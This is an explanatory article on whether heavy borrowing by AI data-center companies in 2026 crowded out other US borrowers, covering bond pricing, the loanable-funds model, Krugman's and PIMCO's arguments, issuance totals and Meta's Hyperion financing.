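# Is AI borrowing crowding out other borrowers? The United States debate of October 2026

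## What crowding out means and how markets price a loan

Crowding out happens when one borrower's or investor's demand raises costs, so that others borrow or invest less than they otherwise would. For most of the term's history, that borrower was a government running a deficit. In 2026 analysts began applying the term to the companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that these companies were borrowing so much in United States capital markets that other borrowers were paying more or going without loans. Whether that is true depends on how bond markets price loans and how much more lenders will lend when the price rises.

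### Bonds, yields and spreads

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold $20 billion of bonds in seven lots. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* sets out the terms. Buyers of the largest lot lent $4.25 billion until 2036 at 4.8 percent. For every $1,000 of that debt, Alphabet pays $48 a year and repays the $1,000 in 2036. Longer loans usually pay a higher rate, and Alphabet's bonds due in 2029 pay 3.7 percent while those due in 2066 pay 5.75 percent.

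The yearly payment, or coupon, on a bond like this never changes, but the price changes as the bond is traded, so a new buyer's return differs from the original lender's. The yield is the annual return to a buyer who holds the bond until it matures, and it rises when the price falls. The Securities and Exchange Commission's bulletin *What Are Corporate Bonds?* gives the example of a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of $40. A buyer who pays $1,000 earns 4 percent a year. A buyer who pays $900 earns 5.31 percent, because they receive the same $40 a year on a smaller outlay and gain $100 at maturity. At $1,100, the yield drops to 2.84 percent.

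Because of this arithmetic, a large supply of new bonds can make borrowing more expensive. If sellers have to accept a lower price to find buyers for the extra bonds, the yield on those bonds rises. The prices of older bonds then fall, because investors can get a higher yield on new ones. In an example from another bulletin, the SEC's *Fixed Income Investments*, a government bond paying 3 percent falls from $1,000 to $925 once investors can get 4 percent on a new one. The next borrower has to offer a yield close to the new one.

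United States government bonds, called Treasuries, are the benchmark for all other bonds because investors consider default very unlikely and can sell them easily. The Congressional Budget Office's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026), a paper on a 2025 tax and spending law, splits the ten-year Treasury yield into two parts. One is the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the ten years. The other is the term premium, the extra yield they want for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones.

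A company that borrows pays the Treasury yield plus a credit spread, which is the extra yield on its bond over a Treasury of the same maturity. Markets quote the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, gives an example from a time of much lower interest rates. A bond of the retailer Home Depot yielded 1.765 percent when the Treasury yielded 0.385 percent, so the spread was 1.38 percentage points, or 138 basis points. The spread had been 195 basis points when the company first sold the bond. A spread can move that much because it pays investors for several things, including the chance of default, the difficulty of selling the bond quickly, and the quantity of similar bonds on the market. Only the last of these has much to do with crowding out, so a wider spread on its own may mean only that lenders are more worried about being repaid.

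Rating agencies use letter grades to rate the chance of default. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade, and those rated lower are high yield, or "junk". CCC is near the bottom of the scale. According to the exam-preparation site CertFuel, many pension funds, insurers and banks are not allowed to hold junk bonds and must sell a bond that is downgraded to junk. So the lenders to a company like Alphabet and the lenders to a CCC-rated one are, to a fair extent, different institutions. A glut of highly rated bonds therefore causes a shortage of money for weak companies only if some investors are willing and able to move between the two markets.

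### The loanable-funds model

The standard model of crowding out omits most of this detail and assumes one market with one interest rate. Savers supply funds, and companies that want to build, households that want new houses and a government running a deficit all borrow them. If borrowers want more than savers offer, they bid the rate up until enough of them give up their plans or savers offer enough more to close the gap.

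Macmillan's textbook chapter *What Brings the Supply and Demand for Goods and Services into Equilibrium?* describes a case close to the AI build-out. A new invention, such as the railroad or the computer, has no value until somebody buys track or machines, so it raises the demand for investment at every interest rate. If total saving is fixed, the interest rate rises but total investment doesn't change, so spending on railroads displaces other investment. If people save more when the rate rises, total investment grows, and households pay for part of the railroads by consuming less.

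Crowding out depends heavily on the supply of funds, as an invented example shows. Lending is 1,000 and the interest rate is 4 percent. For each percentage point the rate rises, existing borrowers together want to borrow 50 less. Then a new borrower arrives who wants to borrow 100 whatever the interest rate.

| How supply responds | New interest rate | Total lending | Lending to everyone else | Displaced |
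|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,000 | 6% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Rises by 50 for each point | 5% | 1,050 | 950 | 50 |
| Fully elastic: any amount at 4% | 4% | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0 |

With a fixed supply, the rate rises until other borrowers have cut back by the full 100. If savers respond somewhat, the rate rises half as far, new saving covers 50 and other borrowers cut back by 50. If lenders will provide any amount at the going rate, other borrowers don't cut back at all. In general, if other borrowers cut back by *d* for each percentage point and savers add *s*, the share of the new borrowing that displaces other borrowing is *d* / (*d* + *s*). In the middle row that is 50 / (50 + 50), or one half. If savers added 150 per point instead, the share would be a quarter.

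The newcomer in the example borrows the same amount whatever the interest rate. If, like the other borrowers, it wanted 50 less for each point the rate rose, then with supply fixed the rate would stop at 5 percent, the newcomer would borrow 50, and the others would lose 50 instead of 100. Borrowers who are insensitive to the rate crowd out others the most, which is why people noticed when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called much of the AI companies' issuance "almost yield-agnostic" (quoted in Ma (2026), *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt...*). In this model, the newcomer can also crowd out others without borrowing. A company that pays for its data centers by running down its Treasury holdings by 100 takes 100 out of the supply of funds, which raises the interest rate as much as borrowing 100 would.

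Most of the evidence on the size of this share concerns government deficits. Crouzet's 2025 slides, *CBO crowding out framework*, describe the budget office's current method, in which each extra dollar of demand that a deficit creates lowers private investment by 65 cents. That figure comes from a ratio of the same form as the one above and depends on an estimate of how strongly investment reacts to the cost of capital. Crouzet found that the published research supports anything from about 30 to about 70 cents. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation cites an older rule of thumb from the same office, 33 cents for each dollar of deficit. These figures are all well above zero and well below a dollar. They are some guide to how savers and investors behave, but they are not estimates for AI borrowing, which reaches different lenders and pays for different things.

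### How the phrase turned round

In its older usage, "crowding out" referred to government spending displacing private spending. Carlson and Spencer (1975), in *Crowding Out and Its Critics*, asked whether the amount displaced was nearly equal to the amount the government spent. They called crowding out complete if a dollar of government demand displaced a dollar of private demand, partial if it displaced less, and "over" crowding out if it displaced more. The large federal deficit of 1975–76 had made this a political issue. The same reasoning applies to any borrower. Dew, in *The Capital Market Crowding Out Problem in Perspective*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco article about that deficit, noted that when any borrower needs to borrow more, the others must compete harder and pay more.

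As recently as May 2025, the worry was the traditional one that public borrowing would crowd out private investment, especially the surge in AI spending. Haver Analytics' *The Bond Market Is Also Asking a Bigger Question About Productivity* (2025) refers to these fears and to an earlier post by Kevin Gaynor arguing that they were probably misplaced. By August 2026, according to Ma, Jurrien Timmer of the fund manager Fidelity was writing of "reverse crowding out", in which AI companies' borrowing raises the Treasury's borrowing costs. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* also notes the reversal. Global Finance's *AI* instead uses "crowding out" for the difficulty that other companies may have in raising or refinancing money. In 2026, then, the term could mean that AI companies were making borrowing harder for the government, for other companies, or for both.

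### Three channels

The one-rate model doesn't distinguish between these because every borrower in it pays the same rate. Real borrowers pay a Treasury yield plus a spread, and either part can move. For example, a hypothetical manufacturer that borrows at 6 percent might pay a 4.5 percent Treasury yield plus a spread of 150 basis points.

If AI borrowing draws investors away from Treasuries and pushes the Treasury yield up to 5 percent, the manufacturer pays 6.5 percent. This is the rate channel, and it raises costs for everyone whose loan follows Treasury yields, including home buyers and the government itself. For federal borrowing, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that when the ten-year Treasury yield rises by one percentage point, companies' borrowing rates and cost of equity rise by 0.8 points, and private investment ends up 4.6 percent lower each year. Because companies' borrowing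 rates rise by less than the Treasury yield, the spread between them should shrink a little. Crowding out through the rate channel can therefore happen even when spreads are narrow.

If instead the Treasury yield stays at 4.5 percent and the manufacturer's spread widens to 200 basis points, it also pays 6.5 percent, but rates for home buyers and the Treasury don't rise. This is the spread channel, in which crowding out raises the premium that particular companies pay over Treasury yields. GlobeSt (2026), a trade publication for commercial real estate, published an account of how it might work for property loans. The investors who buy property debt also buy AI companies' bonds, which are highly rated and easy to sell. Property borrowers can still raise money, but they have to offer investors more. The AI companies' borrowing can also widen their own spreads. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported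 a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that investors might want wider spreads before they took more of the largest cloud companies' debt.

The resource channel can operate without any borrowing. A company with plenty of cash that hires electricians, orders transformers and contracts for power leaves less of each for other builders, who pay more or wait. The same can happen inside a single firm when spending on AI uses up the budget for other equipment. Whether an investment project was dropped for lack of money or lack of workers matters a good deal for policy, because easier credit would not help a factory owner who can't find an electrician.

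### Why a correlation cannot show it

Each of the three channels involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI borrowing, which nobody observes. In the Congressional Budget Office's notation, a change likewise always means a difference from the baseline projection, the path the office expected without the new law, and never from the year before.

This can change the answer completely. In the invented market, a housing slump might cut what everybody else wants to borrow by 100 at any given rate in the year the new borrower arrives. The two changes would cancel, so the interest rate would stay at 4 percent. The newcomer would borrow 100, and other borrowing would fall from 1,000 to 900. On a chart, that would look like dollar-for-dollar crowding out.

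Those figures are the same under all three supply assumptions, but the true amount of crowding out differs. If supply is fixed, the slump alone would have pushed the rate down to 2 percent and the others would have borrowed 1,000, so the newcomer displaced 100. If savers respond by 50 per point, the rate would have fallen to 3 percent and the others would have borrowed 950, so the newcomer displaced 50. If supply is fully elastic, the others would have borrowed 900 anyway, so the newcomer displaced nothing. The opposite error is also possible, because in a boom other borrowing can hold steady or grow and still be smaller than it would have been without the newcomer.

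Actual data have misled in this way. In a simple correlation that Crouzet reports for the United States, private investment is higher by 0.3 percent of the economy's potential output when the real interest rate is one percentage point higher. Good times probably raise both investment and interest rates, so the correlation does not show that more expensive loans encourage investment. In all the studies in the same comparison that isolate changes in the cost of capital or model companies' decisions directly, investment falls by between 0.2 and 2.5 percent of potential output for each percentage point increase. The largest of those effects came from movements in credit spreads.

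## The argument made in October 2026

Tiffany Wilding is an economist and managing director at PIMCO, a large bond manager, where she runs the forum in which investment staff debate the near-term outlook. In January 2026, she and Andrew Balls, PIMCO's chief investment officer for global fixed income, wrote in *Compounding Opportunity* that the AI build-out "appears to be crowding out other investment, including residential housing" and making homes less affordable (Wilding and Balls, 2026). They gave no figure for the loss and did not say whether it came from more expensive loans or from competition for builders and materials. They mentioned higher interest rates only as a possible later effect of AI investment.

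By autumn, bond yields had risen a good deal. In *Growth Holds, Risks Widen*, an outlook from the weeks before the November midterm elections, Wilding and Balls traced much of the rise to the war in the Middle East, which had pushed up energy prices, and markets now expected central banks to raise interest rates. AI borrowing, they wrote, "may be a contributing factor". The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were borrowing heavily while the Treasury was also selling a lot of debt, and this "could account for some of the rise in yields". They added that the data were more complicated and referred readers to a PIMCO article, "Hyperscalers Are Repricing, Not Displacing (So Far)". The outlook does not use the phrase "crowding out".

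Wilding claimed in 2026 that AI seemed to displace other investment and, separately, that AI borrowing might have raised yields. She did not say in either outlook that the second caused the first, or that riskier companies were paying wider spreads because of AI. Both outlooks describe credit spreads as tight. In July, according to the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, she and a colleague had written that existing data did not fully support the belief that AI raises the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down.

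A note in PIMCO's economics series, Macro Signposts, comes closer to joining the two claims. PIMCO's summary of the note connects the AI boom with higher policy rates and tighter financial conditions, which are "slowing growth in the sectors most sensitive to borrowing costs". The policy rate is the short-term rate that the Federal Reserve sets, and the Fed could raise it in response to a spending boom even if AI companies never sold a bond. According to a PIMCO commentary on Advisor Perspectives, a website for financial advisers, large American technology companies want to invest more than $1 trillion a year.

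### Krugman's argument

Krugman (2026) made the boldest statement of the argument on 6 October, writing in *AI Versus Everything Else* that spending on data centers was crowding out investment in everything else in the economy. Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, began with the textbook case of a government deficit, which he said crowds out private investment only when the economy is near full employment. In a slump, extra spending strengthens the economy and can make companies more willing to invest, an effect called crowding in. Krugman judged that the 2026 economy, with fairly low unemployment and elevated inflation, was close enough to full employment for crowding out, and that a surge in private spending would raise interest rates just as a deficit does. In a post two days earlier, he had called the AI boom the main cause of the rise in long-term rates.

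He then argued that higher rates barely slow AI spending itself, because most of the money goes on equipment and software that lose their value quickly. Suppose a company pays 6 percent a year for its funds, a chip loses 25 percent of its value each year, and a building loses 3 percent. The chip then costs the company 31 percent of its purchase price each year, and the building costs 9 percent. If the interest rate rises to 7 percent, the yearly cost of the chip goes up by about 3 percent and that of the building by 11 percent. On this reasoning, the AI boom should hurt investment in houses and other buildings most, and investment in short-lived machines least.

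Krugman offered two charts as evidence. One, from the financier Steven Rattner, compares data-center construction with the construction of housing, offices and factories. The other, his own, shows that investment in information processing and software has risen as a share of GDP since the beginning of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. The second chart combines buildings and machines under "all other investment", so it cannot show whether investment fell most in long-lived assets, as his mechanism implies. Both charts are also open to the objection that a housing slump unrelated to AI borrowing would look the same.

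Krugman repeated the calculation for the technology boom of the 1990s and found that other investment rose along with technology investment. He attributed most of the difference between the two periods to a surge of foreign money into the United States, which in effect paid for the 1990s boom. He saw no sign of a similar surge in the 2026 balance-of-payments data. If he is right, the supply of funds in the 1990s was close to the elastic case in the loanable-funds model.

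This argument is in some tension with an earlier post, *Warning*, in which Krugman wrote that economists had "consistently had a hard time finding evidence" that interest rates affect business investment at all. If that is so, higher rates could still hold back home building, which is not business investment, but they would be a poor explanation for a fall in spending on factories. The studies that Crouzet compared do find an effect once they isolate changes in the cost of capital, so the October argument may be the better supported of the two. Krugman could also rely on two mechanisms that do not depend on interest rates. Data centers use scarce electricity, and their demand for memory chips has raised prices for makers of cars and personal computers.

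Krugman also denied that private companies' decision to shift toward AI proves that the shift makes economic sense. He argued that the tax code, especially the changes in the 2025 tax law, in effect subsidizes data centers, and that companies make expensive mistakes, such as the $80 billion that Meta spent on its "metaverse". Whether the shift makes economic sense is a separate question from whether crowding out is happening, because displacement would do the economy little harm if the data centers turned out to be worth more than the houses and factories that would otherwise have been built.

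Four days after Krugman's post, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a progressive think tank in Washington, went at least as far in a blog post, claiming that the economy had come to depend almost entirely on an AI bubble, which was crowding out most other forms of investment. Robert Armstrong discussed the post in *هل قاعدة الاقتصاد الأمريكي ضيقة مثل سوق أسهمه؟* (Armstrong, 2026), the Arabic version of a Financial Times column on whether the American economy is as narrowly based as its stock market. He disagreed about the dependence, because the share of industries that were growing matched its average over the past 20 years. He also cited a Federal Reserve estimate that the AI boom had added about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, perhaps a quarter of the total. This is good evidence against the claim that only AI is keeping the economy going, but weaker evidence against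 crowding out, since an industry can keep increasing its output for some time after it has cut back on new buildings and machines.

### Four premises

As an argument about borrowing, the case needs four premises:

1. AI companies borrow a great deal, whatever it costs.
2. Lenders' money does not stretch to match.
3. Treasury yields, or other companies' credit spreads, rise as a result.
4. Other investment falls for that reason.

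The first claim would be false if AI companies shrank or postponed their bond sales when yields rose. It would be weakened less if they paid for more of their data centers in cash, since that can also crowd out others. Krugman writes about spending throughout and hardly mentions bonds. Wilding and Balls do stress the borrowing, and report that the largest hyperscalers have moved from paying out of operating cash flow to issuing debt and taking on off-balance-sheet commitments.

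The second premise appears clearly in PIMCO's commentary on Advisor Perspectives, as part of a popular narrative about rising yields. In that narrative, AI companies and the Treasury "draw from the same pool of investor capital", so yields have to rise before investors will hold all the new debt. The premise fails if the pool can grow without much rise in yields, because households save more, foreigners send more money or banks lend more. Krugman's account of the 1990s is an example of such growth.

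Reports that lenders had reached their limit support this premise less than they seem to. On 16 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Wall Street appeared to be hitting its limit on AI and that financiers were beginning to doubt openly whether all the spending could pay off. The following month, Blakeley (2026) cited in *The AI boom is running out of credit* a credit fund's warning that the industry may have been too complacent in counting on "unlimited debt capital". But Blakeley thinks the amount of money in the world is the wrong question, because investors will find the money for a company if they believe in its future profits. A lender who turns down a data center because the loan looks bad still has the money and may well lend it to somebody else. Crowding out requires a shortage that reaches borrowers whose own prospects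 have not changed.

The third premise requires AI borrowing to have caused some of the rise in the ten-year Treasury yield, which was about 4.2 percent in mid-January, according to Wilding and Balls, and 5.2 percent by mid-October, according to Armstrong. The premise would fail if energy prices and the Federal Reserve explained the whole rise and other companies' spreads had not changed. In their autumn outlook, Wilding and Balls ruled out worries about government debt as a significant cause, partly because yields had also risen in countries with sounder public finances than the United States. The rise in those countries is also evidence against borrowing by American AI companies as a cause, but it is weak evidence because investors move money between countries. PIMCO's credit strategists are more doubtful. In TMTPost's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*, a Chinese news item from September,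 Lotfi Karoui of PIMCO accepts that AI investment may raise real interest rates but finds little evidence that AI debt directly crowds out Treasuries.

AI could also raise interest rates without any borrowing. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported the economist Neil Dutta's argument that AI spending lifts share prices, which encourages more investment and keeps rates high. Rising share prices make it easier for people and companies to spend, so the Federal Reserve may keep policy tighter than it otherwise would. Home buyers would pay more for mortgages in this case too, but limiting AI companies' bond sales would help only if it also slowed AI spending or the rise in share prices.

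The fourth premise can be false even if the first three are true. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that total productive investment stayed flat relative to GDP while technology investment grew. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so could tariffs or a surplus of empty offices. The premise would be weaker if other investment had begun to fall before AI companies borrowed much, or if companies that rely on loans had cut back no more than companies that pay in cash.

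### How much displacement people claim

The claim that AI is crowding out other borrowers can mean any of three things, each requiring very different evidence. The weak version is that other borrowers pay somewhat more than they otherwise would. The middle version is that riskier borrowers can no longer get loans on terms they can afford. The strong version is that AI displaces investment across most of the rest of the economy.

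Economists at Goldman Sachs hold a weak version of the argument and have estimated the size of the effect. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026), they found that crowding out had raised companies' borrowing costs and displaced some construction and some other technology investment, but that the effect was smaller than one might expect. Wilding and Balls make a weaker claim in their autumn outlook, saying only that AI borrowing may have contributed to higher yields. Their January sentence about housing goes further because it concerns investment that did not happen, but they hedged it with "appears" and did not estimate the size of the effect, so it is much weaker than Krugman's claim.

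The middle version has had fewer firm advocates. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Is AI crowding out other investment?*, a reprint of a Project Syndicate opinion essay from 7 September, comes nearest to it. It argues that demand for capital has surged just as saving is declining, and that higher borrowing costs "could squeeze non-AI firms" that want to finance factories and equipment. A squeeze might mean a higher interest rate or a refused loan, and "could" makes it a forecast. West (2026) was similarly careful, telling the Senate Banking Committee in June that AI companies' turn to credit was "potentially producing" a crowding-out effect. She said manufacturers would feel it acutely because they were already coping with tariffs, and that small businesses were already scaling back their investment plans. Neither source shows a sound company failing to get a loan because lenders had put their money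 into AI, and the middle version would need many such cases to be true.

Krugman and the Center for Economic and Policy Research hold the strong version of the argument. A former economic official in the Biden administration took a similar position in a New York Times guest essay, arguing that AI was taking so much land, talent, material and above all money that it was partly to blame for weakness elsewhere in the economy. American Action Forum's *A Quick Refresher on Markets* quotes the essay and calls it "fundamentally misguided".

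The size of the AI boom limits how far the strong version of the argument can be true. The Goldman economists put AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, or roughly 2 percent of GDP and 10 percent of business fixed investment. If each of those dollars had displaced a dollar of other business investment, that other investment would be about a tenth smaller than it would have been without AI. Even that dollar-for-dollar displacement is more than the Congressional Budget Office estimates for government deficits. AI could therefore be reducing most kinds of investment, as the think tank wrote in its post, but it could not have displaced most of the dollars invested elsewhere unless each dollar of AI investment displaced several others.

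## How much AI companies borrow and whether higher rates deter them

The first premise is that AI companies borrow a great deal, whatever it costs. Their borrowing is large by any measure. Whether higher rates deter them is much harder to test, because they have borrowed heavily for little more than a year.

### From cash flow to debt

Until recently the hyperscalers had little need to borrow, because their businesses produced enough cash to pay for new buildings and machines. In *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) report that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had long carried less debt for their size than other American companies. By 2025, however, the five companies' capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, took more than half of the cash that their operations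 brought in.

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) put the five companies' capital expenditure at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projected spending for 2026 exceeds $800 billion, which would be more than the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. They could have sold new shares to fill the gap, but Aldasoro and colleagues point out that AI share prices are volatile and that new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. Debt also spreads the cost of a data center over the years in which it earns money.

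Some of the new debt is private credit, meaning loans that specialist funds negotiate directly with a borrower and then hold. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit. AI companies paid about the same rates as other borrowers in this market, averaging 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark short-term rate, against 6.1 points for the others. The difference remained insignificant after the economists accounted for loan terms and borrower type. But the average loan was only $169 million, far smaller than a hyperscaler's bond, and the comparison predates the surge of 2026.

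Bonds financed more of that surge than forecasters had expected. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast how the hyperscalers would pay for $2.9 trillion of computing capacity between 2025 and 2028. It expected about $800 billion to come from private credit and only $200 billion from corporate debt, according to a March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. But cloud companies and data-center developers sold nearly $368 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026 alone. Some of these bonds were for single projects, which Morgan Stanley may have classed differently, but its forecast for corporate debt still looks far too low. The shift matters for crowding out because new bonds compete more directly with Treasuries and other companies' bonds than privately negotiated loans do.

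### What the totals count

Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 range from under $160 billion to more than $680 billion, largely because they cover different borrowers and different kinds of debt. The narrowest count comes from CFi.CN, a Chinese financial site, and excludes off-balance-sheet financing. It shows that by the end of November, Amazon had sold about $63 billion of bonds, Alphabet $45 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, for a total of $158 billion.

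The figure of $368 billion also includes developers and younger cloud companies. Wallstreetcn, another Chinese site, took it from Bloomberg data at the end of October. The total was more than six times that of a year earlier and made up about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide. But the worldwide count seems to leave out most of the bonds that governments auction. Amazon ranks as the fourth-largest issuer in that count, ahead of France and Britain, although each of those countries borrows several times $63 billion a year. If so, AI's share of the growth in all borrowing, including by governments, would be smaller than a third.

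A broader total reached $599 billion in late November, compared with $226 billion for all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). It includes private debt and leveraged loans (loans to companies that already owe a lot) as well as investment-grade and high-yield bonds. A Federal Reserve measure was above $680 billion at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Fed counts public sales and sales under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell unregistered bonds to large institutions, but leaves out private placements made under another provision of securities law. Its total is higher despite that omission, so the Fed presumably treats more companies, or more of their debt, as AI-related.

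For comparison, all investment-grade companies in the United States, including banks and drug makers, sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds from January to July. Ma attributes that figure to the market strategist Ed Yardeni, who put it 27 percent above the 2025 pace. That is an increase of about $360 billion. AI companies probably accounted for much of it, although their worldwide totals also include bonds sold in other currencies to investors abroad.

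All these issuance totals are gross, meaning they count every new bond or loan without subtracting the old debt that companies repay. The net amount matters more for crowding out. When a manufacturer sells a $1 billion bond to repay one that is falling due, the holders of the old bond get $1 billion back and can buy the new one, so the manufacturer takes no extra money from the supply of funds. Much ordinary corporate borrowing is refinancing of this kind. The hyperscalers had much less old debt to repay, so most of their bond sales are new borrowing. CFi.CN estimates that their debt, net of repayments, has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024.

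AI companies' share of net borrowing is therefore probably higher than their share of gross bond sales. Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group, a fundraising adviser, estimated the gross share at 25 percent, up from 4 percent two years earlier. The estimate appears in The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), an AFP story from 6 October, which also put the technology sector's borrowing at about $500 billion in nine months and reported that Goldman Sachs expected $1.2 trillion in 2027.

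### The $10.3 trillion projection

Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, tried to estimate the total cost of the build-out. He began with a 200-megawatt data-center campus, which uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. It costs $8.2 billion ($41 billion per gigawatt), of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure.

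He then added up the planned projects, counting only half of the capacity that had no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). This gave 183 gigawatts finished by 2032 and 118 gigawatts later. At the starting price, the 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. His total for 2025–2032 is higher, at $10.3 trillion, because he assumed that costs would rise by 4 percent a year and that developers would already be spending on the later projects. Spread over eight years, that is 3.63 percent of GDP a year.

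The projection describes plans, few of which are fully funded yet, and it has changed considerably between drafts. The figure was $8.2 trillion in the March version. In the October version, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2 percent of GDP a year, for 188 gigawatts. EconoTimes notes that neither of the later versions explains the change. Much of the change probably comes from leaving out early spending on projects that finish after 2032, since 188 gigawatts would by itself cost roughly $9 trillion with costs rising 4 percent a year.

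Even the lower estimate would make this the largest infrastructure boom in American history relative to the economy. In the Brookings podcast *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh compared it with railroad building, which averaged about 2.2 percent of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, and with the interstate highways and the telecoms boom, which he put at about 1.1 percent each. According to 许's Chinese account of the podcast, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, he cautioned that the historical figures do not all use the same definitions, that railroad investment passed 4 percent of GDP in some years, and that the railroad average leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The last caveat may matter more than he suggested, because about two-thirds of the AI figure is computing equipment. Without it, the buildings and power infrastructure come to about 1.2 percent of GDP a year, well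 below the railroads.

Aldasoro and colleagues had concluded in January that the AI boom was not especially large by historical standards. The rise in investment, about 1 percent of GDP, was similar in size to the shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the 1990s technology boom. But they were measuring what companies had spent by 2025, while Van Nieuwerburgh was projecting to 2032. They expected spending on data centers alone to reach 0.8 to 1.3 percent of GDP within five years. That range already looks low beside the Goldman economists' estimate of 2 percent for 2026, though that estimate covers all AI investment.

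Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reported that in the September draft the finished data centers would need about $3.7 trillion in revenue a year, roughly 9 percent of GDP, to earn a 10 percent return. The October figure is $3.55 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), this is what the facilities would need once they were all running normally, not a sales forecast. Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that half of revenue would remain as cash after running costs and that computing equipment would last six years. If only a third remained, the requirement would rise to $5.38 trillion.

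None of these projections includes an estimate of how much of the money will be borrowed. In Morgan Stanley's forecast, about 40 percent of spending came from debt. If the same share of the $10.3 trillion were borrowed, AI companies would borrow about $515 billion a year, close to what they had already borrowed by the autumn of 2026. Goldman's forecast for 2027 is more than twice as high, so either the debt share is rising or the borrowing is coming earlier.

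### Hyperion

Meta chose a more expensive form of debt for Hyperion, a data center of about two gigawatts that it is developing in Louisiana. Meta owned the whole project before selling 80 percent to funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 a financing company called Beignet borrowed $27 billion for the venture against assets worth about $30 billion, so debt paid for roughly 90 percent. By Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, the buildings and power infrastructure alone would cost about $30 billion, and the computing equipment about $56 billion more.

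Beignet's lenders receive a yield of 6.58 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the same amount in its own name for at least one percentage point less. An extra percentage point on $27 billion costs $270 million a year, which Meta pays through higher rent. He estimates the total extra cost over the life of the debt at more than $5 billion.

In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet. It has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, which run from 2029 until the debt matures in 2049, and it may leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the venture sells the property, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. Meta will therefore have to either keep paying rent or honor the guarantee, but American accounting rules do not yet require it to record either as a liability. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this helps Meta's credit rating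 and, above all, its share price, because investors value the company more like a software business than an owner of infrastructure. If he is right, Meta did consider the cost of the debt, but accepted it in exchange for a higher share price.

Arrangements of this kind make borrowing difficult to add up. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of hyperscaler lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on balance sheets. The Bank of England also counted debts and, according to EconoTimes, estimated that the companies could be liable for a little more than $4 trillion. Adding either number to the issuance totals would count some borrowing twice. The $27 billion that investors lent for Hyperion, for example, would appear both as Beignet's bond and as Meta's rent.

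### What one more percentage point costs

Van Nieuwerburgh's campus can also show why a hyperscaler might care little about interest rates. Suppose the computing equipment lasts six years, the building and power infrastructure last 30, and investors want a 10 percent annual return on all their money. Equal yearly payments, like those on a mortgage, then have to cover the $8.2 billion plus that return. If running costs take half of revenue, yearly revenue must be twice the payment.

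| Case | Yearly payment to investors | Revenue needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% return, equipment lasts six years | $1.56 billion | $3.12 billion | |
| 11% return, equipment lasts six years | $1.62 billion | $3.25 billion | +4% |
| 10% return, equipment lasts five years | $1.75 billion | $3.51 billion | +12% |
| 10% return, equipment lasts three years | $2.53 billion | $5.06 billion | +62% |

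An extra percentage point of interest costs the campus about $60 million a year. Writing off the equipment in equal parts over six years costs about $930 million a year. If the chips become obsolete one year early, the required revenue rises three times as much as it does with the extra point of interest. The last row agrees closely with Van Nieuwerburgh's model, in which a three-year equipment life raises the required revenue by 61 percent, from $3.55 trillion to $5.7 trillion.

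If anything, the table overstates the effect of higher interest rates, because it applies the extra percentage point to every dollar of funding. If a company borrows 40 percent of the money and its shareholders require the same return as before, the revenue it needs rises by less than 2 percent. Taxes reduce that increase further. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) points out that the federal tax code subsidizes corporate borrowing for data centers. A company that can deduct all its interest at the 21 percent federal rate pays only 79 cents of each extra dollar of interest after tax.

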